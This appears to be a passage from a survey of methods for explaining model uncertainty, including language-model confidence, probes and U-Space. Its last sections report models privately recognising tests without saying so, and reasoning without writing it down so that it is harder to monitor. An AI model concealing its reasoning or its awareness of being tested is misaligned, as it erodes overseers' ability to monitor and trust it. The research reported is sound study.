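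Bley and colleagues used the method on an ensemble that forecast German electricity prices. In February 2020, when a storm brought extremely high wind power, the models disagreed strongly about the next day's prices. Part of the disagreement came from the combination of high renewable production and low demand around midnight, so the researchers looked at the gap between demand and renewable production. They found that, throughout the month, uncertainty tended to be high when this gap was small. Assigning separate shares of the uncertainty to demand and production would not have pointed them to the gap.

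With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, too many to read through, so the researchers tried two summaries. The first keeps only the single-feature variances. For B these would be 0.0024 and 0.0384, which leaves out almost a third of the disagreement. The second splits each pair's amount equally between its two features, which would give 0.012 and 0.048. The first summary did better in their tests, even though it discards the interactions that the method was designed to find. The researchers suggest that interactions depend on the exact values of both features, so they stop being informative once a test changes those values.

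### Changing the input until the model is sure

Another approach is to alter the input until the model's uncertainty is low, so the user can compare the two versions. CLUE, a method from 2021, searches for a low-uncertainty input that resembles the original. It does this with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic inputs.

A plain comparison shows which pixels differ, but not how much each one contributed to the uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, add a step that measures this:

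1. Find a realistic image, close to the original, that the model puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty.
2. Use the generative model to produce a gradual series of realistic images leading from that one back to the original.
3. At each small step, credit every pixel with the change in entropy that it causes.
4. Add up each pixel's credits.

The series starts at almost zero entropy, so the credits add up to nearly all the uncertainty in the original image. An older method, integrated gradients, usually starts from a black or white image and moves to the original in a straight line. The images along that line are unlike any in the training data, which adds noise to the result.

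For patient B, the search might return a similar scan without the lesion, on which all five models agree. That would be good evidence that the lesion causes their disagreement on the original scan. It would not help the doctor decide how to treat B, who still has the lesion, and it would not show that the system's original prediction was right, because the search only looks for images that the system confidently assigns to that same class. The method also needs a generative model that can draw the relevant features, and one trained on the clinic's records may draw rare lesions poorly if the records contain too few of them.

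### Why a prediction interval is wide

A prediction can also look uncertain because of other cases. When a system predicts a number, conformal prediction commonly sets the width of the interval from the errors on all the held-out cases, including many that have little in common with the new one. Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *ConformaDecompose*, measure how much of the width comes from such cases:

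1. Calculate the usual interval from all the held-out cases.
2. Group those cases by their features, the model's prediction and the model's instability, such as the spread of predictions within an ensemble.
3. Reduce the weight of the group least like the new case almost to zero, and recalculate the interval.
4. Keep the new interval if it is no wider, then repeat with the next group.

They demonstrate this with used-car prices. For a seven-year-old car with 43,628 miles, listed at about $40,300, the interval narrowed by 6.4%, from $4,855.40 to $4,545.24. Very old, high-mileage cars were the main source of the extra width. A dealer would learn from this that part of the uncertainty does not come from the car being priced, which a list of that car's features could not show.

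But the size of that part depends heavily on how many groups of held-out cars the builder chooses. The interval narrowed by 2.7% with two groups, 6.4% with four, 23.2% with six and 18.8% with eight. An explanation that attributes a fixed percentage of the width to unlike cases is therefore misleading unless it states the number of groups.

The narrower intervals also miss the right answer more often. On four other datasets, the intervals narrowed by 7% to 15% and contained the right answer in 85% to 87% of cases, against a target of 90%. Yapicioglu and colleagues claim no guarantee for these intervals and offer them only as a diagnosis. The remaining width may also be reducible. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the narrowest intervals averaged 4.9 wide and covered 87% of cases. Conformalized quantile regression, which trains a model to predict the two ends of the interval, averaged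 1.2 and covered 89%. The researchers attribute this difference to aggressive shrinking that removes aleatoric uncertainty, but the coverage suggests that most of the extra width was unnecessary.

They also report that the reducible width correlates strongly with the model's instability on a case, often above 0.9. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, which makes every width a multiple of the instability figure. When they divided the reduction by the original width, which cancels that figure, the correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.90. The method can show a user which past cases widened an interval, but these results do not establish that unstable predictions have a larger reducible share.

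### Several outcomes that depend on one another

Many systems predict several related outcomes, such as whether a patient will have a fever today and tomorrow. Suppose the chance is 0.50 on each day for every patient, so each day taken separately has one bit of uncertainty. In some patients the two days are independent, and the uncertainty about both together is two bits. In patients with a certain infection, the fever either lasts for both days or never appears, so the uncertainty about both together is only one bit. An attribution that treats the days separately would give the infection no share, although the infection halves the uncertainty about the two days together.

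Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend the entropy method to cover this. They calculate each feature's share of three quantities:

- **Separate:** the uncertainty about each outcome alone, which is 1 + 1 bits for patients with the infection
- **Sequential:** the uncertainty about each outcome once the earlier ones are known, which is 1 + 0 bits
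- **Joint:** the uncertainty about all the outcomes together, which is 1 bit

A feature's sequential shares always add up to its joint share, so they show where in the sequence its effect appears. Subtracting its joint share from the sum of its separate shares gives its effect on the dependence between outcomes.

A test of this used artificial data with four outcomes and four features whose roles were set in advance. One feature, which affected only the correlation between outcomes, received exactly zero in the separate calculation and had the largest negative effect in the sequential one. In a model of bicycle rentals over eight two-hour blocks, a weekend day's 6 a.m. temperature lowered the joint uncertainty and made the blocks much more dependent on one another, so rentals early in that day were a better guide to the rest of it.

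The method also distinguished between two models that forecast electricity use almost equally well. Dependence between time steps accounted for a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, than for DeepAR, which predicts one step at a time. But two ways of calculating that share for Chronos gave substantially different estimates, so its size is uncertain. The attributions also mix uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from lack of knowledge unless the model already separates them, and calculating them exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

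### Testing the attributions

No one can look up how much of a model's uncertainty comes from a given feature, so one way to test an attribution method is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. Watson and colleagues added noise to one randomly chosen feature in each of four datasets, and the share of uncertainty attributed to each feature clearly identified the noisy one. They also built a dataset in which five features controlled how noisy the outcome was and five others controlled only its average. The uncertainty shares of the second five stayed near zero. When they deleted half the data, the shares ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.682, which is better than guessing but still puts about one pair in three in the wrong order.

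Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, using photographs from which they had removed everyone wearing glasses. For test photographs of people with glasses, the method traced much of the disagreement between the networks to the glasses. After further training on the missing photographs, the disagreement fell, mostly in the part attributed to the glasses, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. A similar test with hats gave similar results. This is the closest any of these tests comes to showing that a builder can use an attribution to decide which data to collect. However, the researchers examined the 100 photographs whose uncertainty had fallen most, which favoured the method.

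The more common test removes features in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the uncertainty falls. Bley and colleagues ran it on seven datasets, using the 100 most uncertain test cases in each. A lower score means a faster fall:

| Method | Average score, deep ensembles | Average score, Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance method, single features only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
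| Covariance method, pairs split equally | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Same attribution method without covariance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley values estimated by sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |

The covariance method had the best average, but its lead over the simpler version of the same attribution was modest. On one of the seven datasets, when both methods were used with deep ensembles, sampled Shapley values scored 0.357, better than the covariance method's 0.375.

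Perez and colleagues blurred pixels instead of removing them. On a task of detecting smiles, blurring the pixels that their method ranked highest removed 39% of the uncertainty by the 10% mark of the test, compared with 3% for CLUE's ranking and 9% for ordinary integrated gradients. On handwritten digits, a straight line from the same confidently classified image did just as well as the elaborate path. The scores depend on the strength of the blur, which the researchers tuned for each task, and a much stronger blur made every method score worse. This test would work poorly for patient B, because blur is one of the things that made the models disagree.

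*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. They may remove the top features, keep only them, or check that the shares add up to the right total. Some methods pass the last check by construction. For example, B's Shapley shares would add up to 0.05 even if the system had filled in the hidden features badly.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, 2026) compares combinations of uncertainty estimates and attribution methods on eight measures. One of them, conveyance, is whether a deliberate increase in epistemic uncertainty shows up in the features' shares. Methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, did better on conveyance and consistency than methods that perturb the input. No single measure was enough to identify the best method, so a builder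 has to decide which property matters for a given explanation. For a doctor deciding whether to repeat B's scan, conveyance matters more than whether the shares add up exactly to the total uncertainty.

### How much an explanation varies

Attributions of predictions are themselves uncertain, often because the method relies on random sampling. LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model that imitates the complex model near the input (Cresswell, 2025, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*). It creates random variations of the input, gets the complex model's prediction for each, and fits the linear model to those predictions, counting the closest variations most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. A second run draws different variations, so it can produce different weights for the same patient, and two features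 of similar importance may swap ranks.

Bayesian versions of LIME and of SHAP, a set of tools for estimating Shapley values, put an interval around each feature's share. An interval that reflects only the random sampling will narrow as the builder draws more variations, whether or not the models agree. In the breakdown of B's estimates, the lesion contributes 0.21 on average, but three of the models give it 0.05 and two give it 0.45. A very narrow interval around 0.21 could be correct and still not show this disagreement. A doctor should see the spread between the models too, because it comes from the system's lack of knowledge and more sampling won't remove it.

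Watson and colleagues use conformal prediction to build a different kind of interval. They compute a feature's share for many held-out cases, then find a range that will contain a new case's share with, say, 90% probability. This shows how much the feature's importance varies between patients. If the range for blur is narrow and close to zero, blur rarely matters much. But the range is the same for every patient, so it is not a margin of error for B's 0.015.

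### Weaker explanations where knowledge is weak

A model's lack of knowledge may also make explanations of its predictions less reliable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) tested this on four tabular datasets. The tasks were to grade wines as low or high quality, sort beans into seven varieties, sort rice into two, and identify where proteins are located in *E. coli* bacteria. The five kinds of model were logistic regression, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), a small neural network, and LightGBM and CatBoost, which both build trees in sequence. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and two gradient methods.

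To measure stability, the researchers disturbed the input slightly, explained the prediction again and scored how closely the two rankings of features matched, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. As they increased the disturbance, epistemic uncertainty usually rose while stability fell. This finding is weaker than it looks because each correlation compares averages at only three to seven levels of disturbance, and a stronger disturbance could affect uncertainty and stability separately. The same limits apply to their test on photographs of tomato leaves, where the correlation was a perfect −1.0 across seven levels.

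A second test avoids this problem. For the wine, bean and rice data, the researchers divided cases by the random forest's epistemic uncertainty before disturbing them, and took 50 cases from each third. At every level of noise, explanations were most stable for low-uncertainty cases, a little less stable for the middle group, and much less stable for high-uncertainty cases.

They then measured how much average stability improves if a system withholds explanations for the most uncertain half of cases:

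| Data | Random forest with SHAP, all cases | Most uncertain half withheld | Neural network with LIME, all cases | Most uncertain half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

An explanation counts as stable here if it scores at least 0.7. Withholding half of the random forest's explanations raised the stable share from about 81% to 99.6% for beans and from about 88% to 100% for rice, but only from about 65% to 74% for wine. The researchers suggest that people's subjective quality ratings make the wine data noisy throughout, so epistemic uncertainty does little to separate good explanations from bad ones. With LIME, stability on the wine data fell slightly. Withholding also discarded around 40% of the stable explanations in each of the three datasets.

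The evidence on faithfulness is less clear. The researchers removed the features that SHAP ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved much further for cases with low epistemic uncertainty, which they take as a sign that the explanations for those cases were more faithful. But a confident prediction also has further to move. An uncertain prediction might barely change because no feature influenced it much, and an explanation that assigned every feature a small contribution would then be faithful.

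Another test added columns of pure noise to the data and retrained the models. Explanations of the more uncertain cases assigned more importance to the noise. These explanations were less sensible, but they may still have been faithful, because a faithful explanation would show the noise if the model relied on it. Someone building the model would find that useful, and a doctor would need to know it before acting on the prediction.

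### Withholding or changing the explanation

Mikriukov and colleagues propose gating, which means checking epistemic uncertainty before producing an explanation. If the uncertainty is above a chosen threshold, a system could either withhold the explanation or switch to a slower, more thorough method. Their experiments measured the effects of withholding, so we don't yet know whether a slower method would produce stable explanations in the unstable cases. The check takes little computation by comparison, since estimating uncertainty with dropout took 50 runs of the neural network, while one LIME explanation took 5,000. The right threshold differs between datasets.

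Gating also relies on the uncertainty estimate. An ensemble whose members agree on a wrong answer would pass the check, and the doctor would get an explanation that looked reliable.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, go further and let the type of uncertainty determine the type of explanation:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, reject the usual explanation and report that the model lacks training for this case.
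- If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual, which here means the most similar past case with a different outcome.
- If both are low, show which features mattered most.

A case with high aleatoric uncertainty usually lies where the classes overlap, so a similar case with a different outcome should be easy to find. Listing each feature's share of the uncertainty is less suitable there, because a small change in the input can change the shares. Where the classes are well separated, a short list of features should be stable.

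Zhu and colleagues tested these expectations on ten small datasets. When they estimated uncertainty from each case's nearest neighbours, counterfactuals were closer where aleatoric uncertainty was higher in all ten datasets, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. When they used the entropy split on a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30, and two were positive, contrary to expectation. Feature shares were generally less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, three datasets showed the opposite, but only one still did after the researchers rejected the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty. With the entropy split, rejecting those cases weakened the relationship on five of the ten datasets.

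The first rule has the least evidence. The researchers support it with individual examples, such as an outlying glass sample whose two most important features did not represent it well. They did not test whether people understand or use any of the explanations better. A close counterfactual is also not always useful, since it may differ from the patient in ways that nobody can change.

Under these rules, the system would show patient A's doctor a counterfactual, such as a similar past patient who had a different outcome, because all five models agree and the remaining uncertainty is high. For B, it would withhold the feature shares and report that its training data included too few similar patients. But the rules only work if the estimates can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two estimates nearly always rose together. A system with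 estimates like those would seldom find a case with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, so it would rarely show a counterfactual.

Withholding everything also seems too strict for B, since the doctor is most likely to ask for reasons when the system refers a patient instead of treating them. The system can withhold its explanation of the 0.30, which no single model produced, and still report what makes the models disagree: "Three models give the lesion little weight and two give it a lot. The blurred scan adds to the disagreement. We do not know whether a sharper scan would resolve it."

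## Getting an uncertainty estimate from a language model

The clinic's five models each output a probability of disease. A language model instead generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the clinic used a language model to read patients' notes and answer doctors' questions, the model would by default produce only these token probabilities, but doctors would want to know how likely something is to be true of the patient.

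### The probability of a text

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers have low probabilities even when they are true. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12.

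The choice of words matters as well. Suppose a doctor asks which organism is causing an infection, and the model could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "E. coli" | 0.50 |
| "Escherichia coli" | 0.30 |
| "The cause is E. coli" | 0.10 |
| "Klebsiella" | 0.10 |

The most likely text has a probability of only 0.50, but three of the texts name *E. coli*, and their probabilities add up to 0.90. This total is only the rate at which the model would name *E. coli* if the doctor asked many times. If the model's training texts often repeated a mistake, it could name the wrong organism nine times in ten. To find out whether 0.90 is a good estimate, the clinic has to check the model's calibration on questions with known answers.

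The gap is smaller when each possible answer is a single token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

### Four sources of an estimate

A builder can get an uncertainty estimate from a model's token probabilities, from agreement among several sampled answers, from the confidence the model states when asked, or from its internal states. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time methods of each kind add to one answer, using Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, on a single high-end chip.

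| Source | What it requires | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | Ten more answers and a second model to compare their meanings | At least 55.6 seconds |
| Verbal confidence | Only the ability to ask | 0.3 seconds for a true-or-false version |
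| Internal states | Access to the model's internal numbers, and for some methods hundreds of answers marked right or wrong | From under 0.001 to 4.1 seconds |

The usual way to estimate uncertainty from next-token probabilities is to average their entropy over the whole answer. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring as uncertain just because they are long. But the entropy is also high wherever the model could phrase the same point in several ways.

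**Agreement among answers.** Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with differences in phrasing:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a second model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probability in each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

In the infection example, the entropy is 1.69 bits over the four texts but only 0.47 bits over the two organisms, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. As with an ensemble, the samples can agree on a wrong answer, and if all ten do, the semantic entropy is zero.

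**Verbal confidence.** A user can ask a model how sure it is, even through a commercial service that returns only text. The confidence the model states is often too high. In a related method, P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". This requires access to token probabilities.

**Internal states.** As a model processes each token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right. Braun and colleagues trained several probes on one set of questions and tested them on others. Linear probes and small neural networks had an average AUROC of 75% to 82% on questions like those in training, but 60% to 69% on the other sets (guessing would give 50%). A simpler probe, based on the difference between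 the average states for wrong and right answers, scored lower on questions like those in training but lost only one to four points on the other sets. A clinic that trained a probe on questions about drug doses would have to test it again before relying on it for questions about scans.

### How models compute verbal confidence

When a model gives its confidence as 80%, it may have assessed the answer before being asked, or it may have produced the figure only when asked. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer.

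They concentrated on two tokens, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the rating. A language model's state at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Any sign of confidence at the line break must therefore have formed before the model processed the request. The researchers intervened in four main ways:

- **Steering.** Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. At the colon it peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. At the token after the line break, steering had no effect.
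- **Restoring.** The researchers erased the information about the answer, which reduced the rating to its lowest level. Putting back the original state at the line break alone restored part of the confidence.
- **Swapping.** They replaced the state at the line break with the state from a different question. If the model had been sure of the first answer and unsure of the other, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in front of it had not changed.
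- **Blocking.** With a short request, they stopped the colon from drawing on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

The results suggest that the model assesses an answer while producing it, stores the assessment just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The information probably takes other paths too. With a longer request, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passes through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied. They found a similar pattern in a smaller model, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In the main experiments,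 however, they told the model to give its rating without written reasoning.

The stored assessment is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 71% against 75%.

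A model's stated confidence can reflect an assessment that already existed when the answer was complete, which makes it more suitable for an explanation than a figure made up afterwards. However, that assessment may or may not affect what the model does, and the figure doesn't explain the reason for the doubt.

### Making hedges match the uncertainty

Language models more often express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think" than in numbers. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether such wording matches the model's own uncertainty. They split each answer into separate claims and gave each claim two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is how firmly the wording asserts the claim, as judged by another language model. Confidence is the share of 20 further sampled answers that support the claim. The score for the whole answer is:

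faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model states flatly that a drug is safe in pregnancy, with a decisiveness of 1, but only 8 of 20 further answers agree, so its confidence is 0.4. The gap between the two is 0.6, and the answer scores 0.4. If the model had written "it may be safe", with a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap would have been 0.1 and the score 0.9. This score measures a narrower kind of faithfulness than whether a model reports what produced its decision, because agreement among samples is only an estimate of uncertainty. A model that repeated the same error in all 20 samples would get a perfect score for stating it flatly.

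The researchers tested 16 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on ten sets of questions. They gave every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many answers contained no hedges. With the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

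Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy lowered the wording's faithfulness scores from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.3. Temperature scaling had mixed effects. Developers who correct a model's probabilities therefore still need to check its wording.

The paper's method, MetaFaith, uses a language model to write a better instruction. The most successful version describes an agent that is good at judging its own uncertainty and adds examples of hedged language. On one set of factual questions, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Instructions with the hedged language but no description of self-awareness reached 0.68 or 0.69, so the hedged language accounted for more than half of the gain.

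These gains are hard to interpret because a model can raise its score by hedging everything a little. If confidence levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that hedged every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, the same as the improved GPT-4o-Mini. That hedging wouldn't help a doctor decide which claims to check. Before the new instructions, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across the sets of questions was weak for most models. A builder who tries MetaFaith should also measure the correlation between decisiveness and confidence for individual claims.

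### How U-Space is built

Braun and colleagues' U-Space is an attempt to read both the amount and the kind of uncertainty from a model's internal state. It distinguishes four kinds, which the paper illustrates with questions like these:

| Kind of uncertainty | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The content is unclear or has several readings | How many issues a year does a "biweekly" newsletter have? |
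| Incompleteness | Information is missing | Under-16s pay half price and Sam paid £14. What is the full fare? |
| Conflicting evidence | Claims or sources contradict one another | A manual and a service bulletin give different settings for the same bolts. Which is right? |
| General uncertainty | There is doubt without one of these particular causes | What is the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8? |

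The method builds on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change to the state at a middle layer would, on average, change the words the model goes on to produce. This gives each word a direction in the internal state, and moving the state that way makes the word more likely. Braun and colleagues turn these into four directions for uncertainty:

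1. Take 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from published lists.
2. Sort both lists into the four categories by meaning. "Contradictory", for example, goes under conflicting evidence.
3. Use the lens to find each word's direction, leaving out words that the model splits into several tokens.
4. In each category, average the directions of the uncertain words and subtract the average for the certain words, which removes what the two have in common.
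5. Adjust the four results so that they are at right angles to one another.

None of this requires training or answers marked right or wrong. To check whether the categories exist inside the model as well as in the word lists, the researchers wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. One version has "it" three-quarters full, and the other has "the morning van" three-quarters full. The researchers took the difference between the model's internal states for the two versions, averaged it over the 12 pairs, and looked up the words nearest to the resulting direction. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 vocabulary items, although no prompt contained it. But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities from 0.51 to 0.65 (1 means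 the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Step 5 may therefore separate the categories more sharply than the model does.

### Reading U-Space token by token

For each token, the method measures how far the internal state points along each of the four directions. It rescales these four numbers so that their squares add up to 1, then converts each number a into a positive score:

score = ln(1 + e^(2a))

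Dividing each score by the total gives four shares. If the state points only along the ambiguity direction, ambiguity scores 2.13 and each of the others scores 0.69. The shares are then 51% for ambiguity and about 16% for each of the others, so the state looks mixed even though it involves only ambiguity.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen3.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The uncertainty reading was mostly incompleteness on the tokens stating that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used, and it shifted to conflicting evidence where the answer contrasted Hamlet's love with his cruelty. A doctor could use a reading like this to decide whether to order a test for missing information or check the records to resolve conflicting notes.

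The shares show only the mix of uncertainty, not how much there is. Rescaling discards the overall strength of the four numbers, so a token with hardly any uncertainty still gets four shares that add up to 100%.

For a whole answer, the method takes the four scores at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning, combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares, and multiplies the result by the average token entropy over the reasoning. The combined score is 2.63 if the state points equally towards all four kinds of uncertainty and 0.63 if it points equally away from all four, so the same entropy counts about four times as much in the first case.

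### Testing U-Space against answer length

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. In Braun and colleagues' data, the median wrong answer, including the written reasoning, was between 1.3 and 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the questions. Counting tokens is therefore a fair way to spot errors, and an elaborate method may be doing little more than that. To find out, the researchers sorted each model's answers to each set of questions into ten equal groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. These are the averages for three models on four sets of questions:

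| Estimate | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 68.6% | 52.4% |
| Average token entropy | 67.3% | 65.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| P(True) | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| Feature-Gaps, an internal direction fitted to marked answers | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| U-Space | 71.1% | 69.2% |

U-Space beats answer length as an uncertainty estimate by only 2.5 points across all answers, but by almost 17 points among answers of similar length. Semantic entropy does no better than average token entropy, even though it requires the model to generate ten extra answers and average token entropy requires none.

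The results differed between models. On Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, U-Space scored 65.7% before the length control, below the 67.8% for length alone. On Gemma 4, a method that makes five extra passes through the model did better than U-Space (75.1% against 73.2%). Once the researchers controlled for length, U-Space came first on all three models. Even then, it ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one only about seven times in ten. The tests also left out answers that ran past the length limit or that the researchers could not extract, and some of these may have been the most uncertain.

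In another test, the researchers kept the question and answer fixed and padded the reasoning with counting, up to 20,000 numbers. Measures that add up uncertainty over tokens rose, while measures that average it fell towards the low value for counting. The part of the U-Space score read at the end of the reasoning changed modestly and then levelled off. But the full score multiplies that part by average entropy, so padding would lower it too.

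U-Space detects more than hedging words. About 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts contained none of the words on the uncertainty list, and the score worked equally well on them. U-Space can therefore detect doubt that a person reading the text would miss.

### Steering along the four directions

The researchers also added each direction to Qwen3.5's internal state while it processed a question, which could make the model hesitate over simple questions. In another example, they added the ambiguity direction for 50 tokens in the middle of the reasoning, and the model lost confidence over that stretch. These are individual examples at various steering strengths, and the researchers didn't measure how often steering works. The examples show that the directions can influence what the model writes, but not that a high reading along one of them caused the hesitation in an ordinary answer.

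The labels have less support than the overall score. The AUROC measures whether the combined score identifies wrong answers, not whether "conflicting evidence" is the right label for the cause. The evidence for the labels is the prompt pairs and a few worked examples. Braun and colleagues warn that the readout is "not a calibrated safety detector" and should not replace independent checks where the consequences are serious. Its score only ranks answers, so the clinic would need to use past cases to convert it into a probability before putting it into the expected-cost rule.

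Better lenses may not improve the estimate much. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which leaves out the noisiest parts of the average and more reliably reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It could directly replace the Jacobian lens in U-Space. But an earlier refinement, the R-lens, did not improve Braun and colleagues' readings from early layers.

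### Naming the conflicts in the evidence

A doctor who learns that the uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence will want to know which pieces conflict. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CLUE that identifies them. It is unrelated to the CLUE method of Javier Antorán and colleagues, which alters an input until the model's prediction is confident.

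The method of Sun and colleagues takes a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. Suppose the claim is that a patient's lesion is harmless, and one report describes it as unchanged since last year while another describes it as larger. The method works in three stages:

1. Calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts.
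2. Find pairs of phrases, such as "unchanged" and "larger", that the model links strongly when it reaches its verdict. The links come from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on one token while processing another. A second language model then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. Give the three most important pairs to the original model, and ask it for a verdict and an explanation of how the pairs affect its confidence.

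A stronger version also reduces the model's attention to everything outside the chosen phrases while it writes the explanation.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. They recorded how much each insertion changed the entropy and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the entropy most. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the word was mentioned was negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. With the stronger version, it was positive in all six cases, from 0.02 to 0.10, and statistically significant in four, but still far below a perfect correlation of 1. The explanations mentioned at most 44% of the pairs that the method had found and supplied.

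For each of 40 claims, twelve people ranked three explanations: one from ordinary prompting and two from versions of the new method. They put one of the new explanations first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would have put a new explanation first 67% of the time, because two of the three were new. The study gives some evidence that the new explanations are more helpful, but almost none that people think they are better overall.

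The explanations may miss the source of the model's uncertainty because the method chooses phrases for their importance to the verdict, which may differ from their importance to the uncertainty. In the main experiments, GPT-4o labeled which phrases disagreed, so an explanation can describe a conflict that the original model did not detect. The method also covers only uncertainty that comes from the supplied evidence. If both reports agreed but the model was uncertain because it had little information about such lesions, the method would find no conflict to explain that uncertainty.

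### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach turns the internal state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy writes a description of an internal state, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

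The descriptions can include things that a model's output leaves out. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't say so in its output. The same technique might reveal doubts that an answer omits. But training rewards the descriptions for letting the second copy rebuild the state, not explicitly for being faithful, so the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found.

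Such tools are increasingly needed because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a doubt that affects an answer may therefore never appear in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

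Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but that translating internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a tool reported that the clinic's model was unsure whether a scan was recent, the doctor would have a good reason to look up the date, but the report would not prove that the date had made the model unsure.

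## Testing whether the stated uncertainty affected the choice

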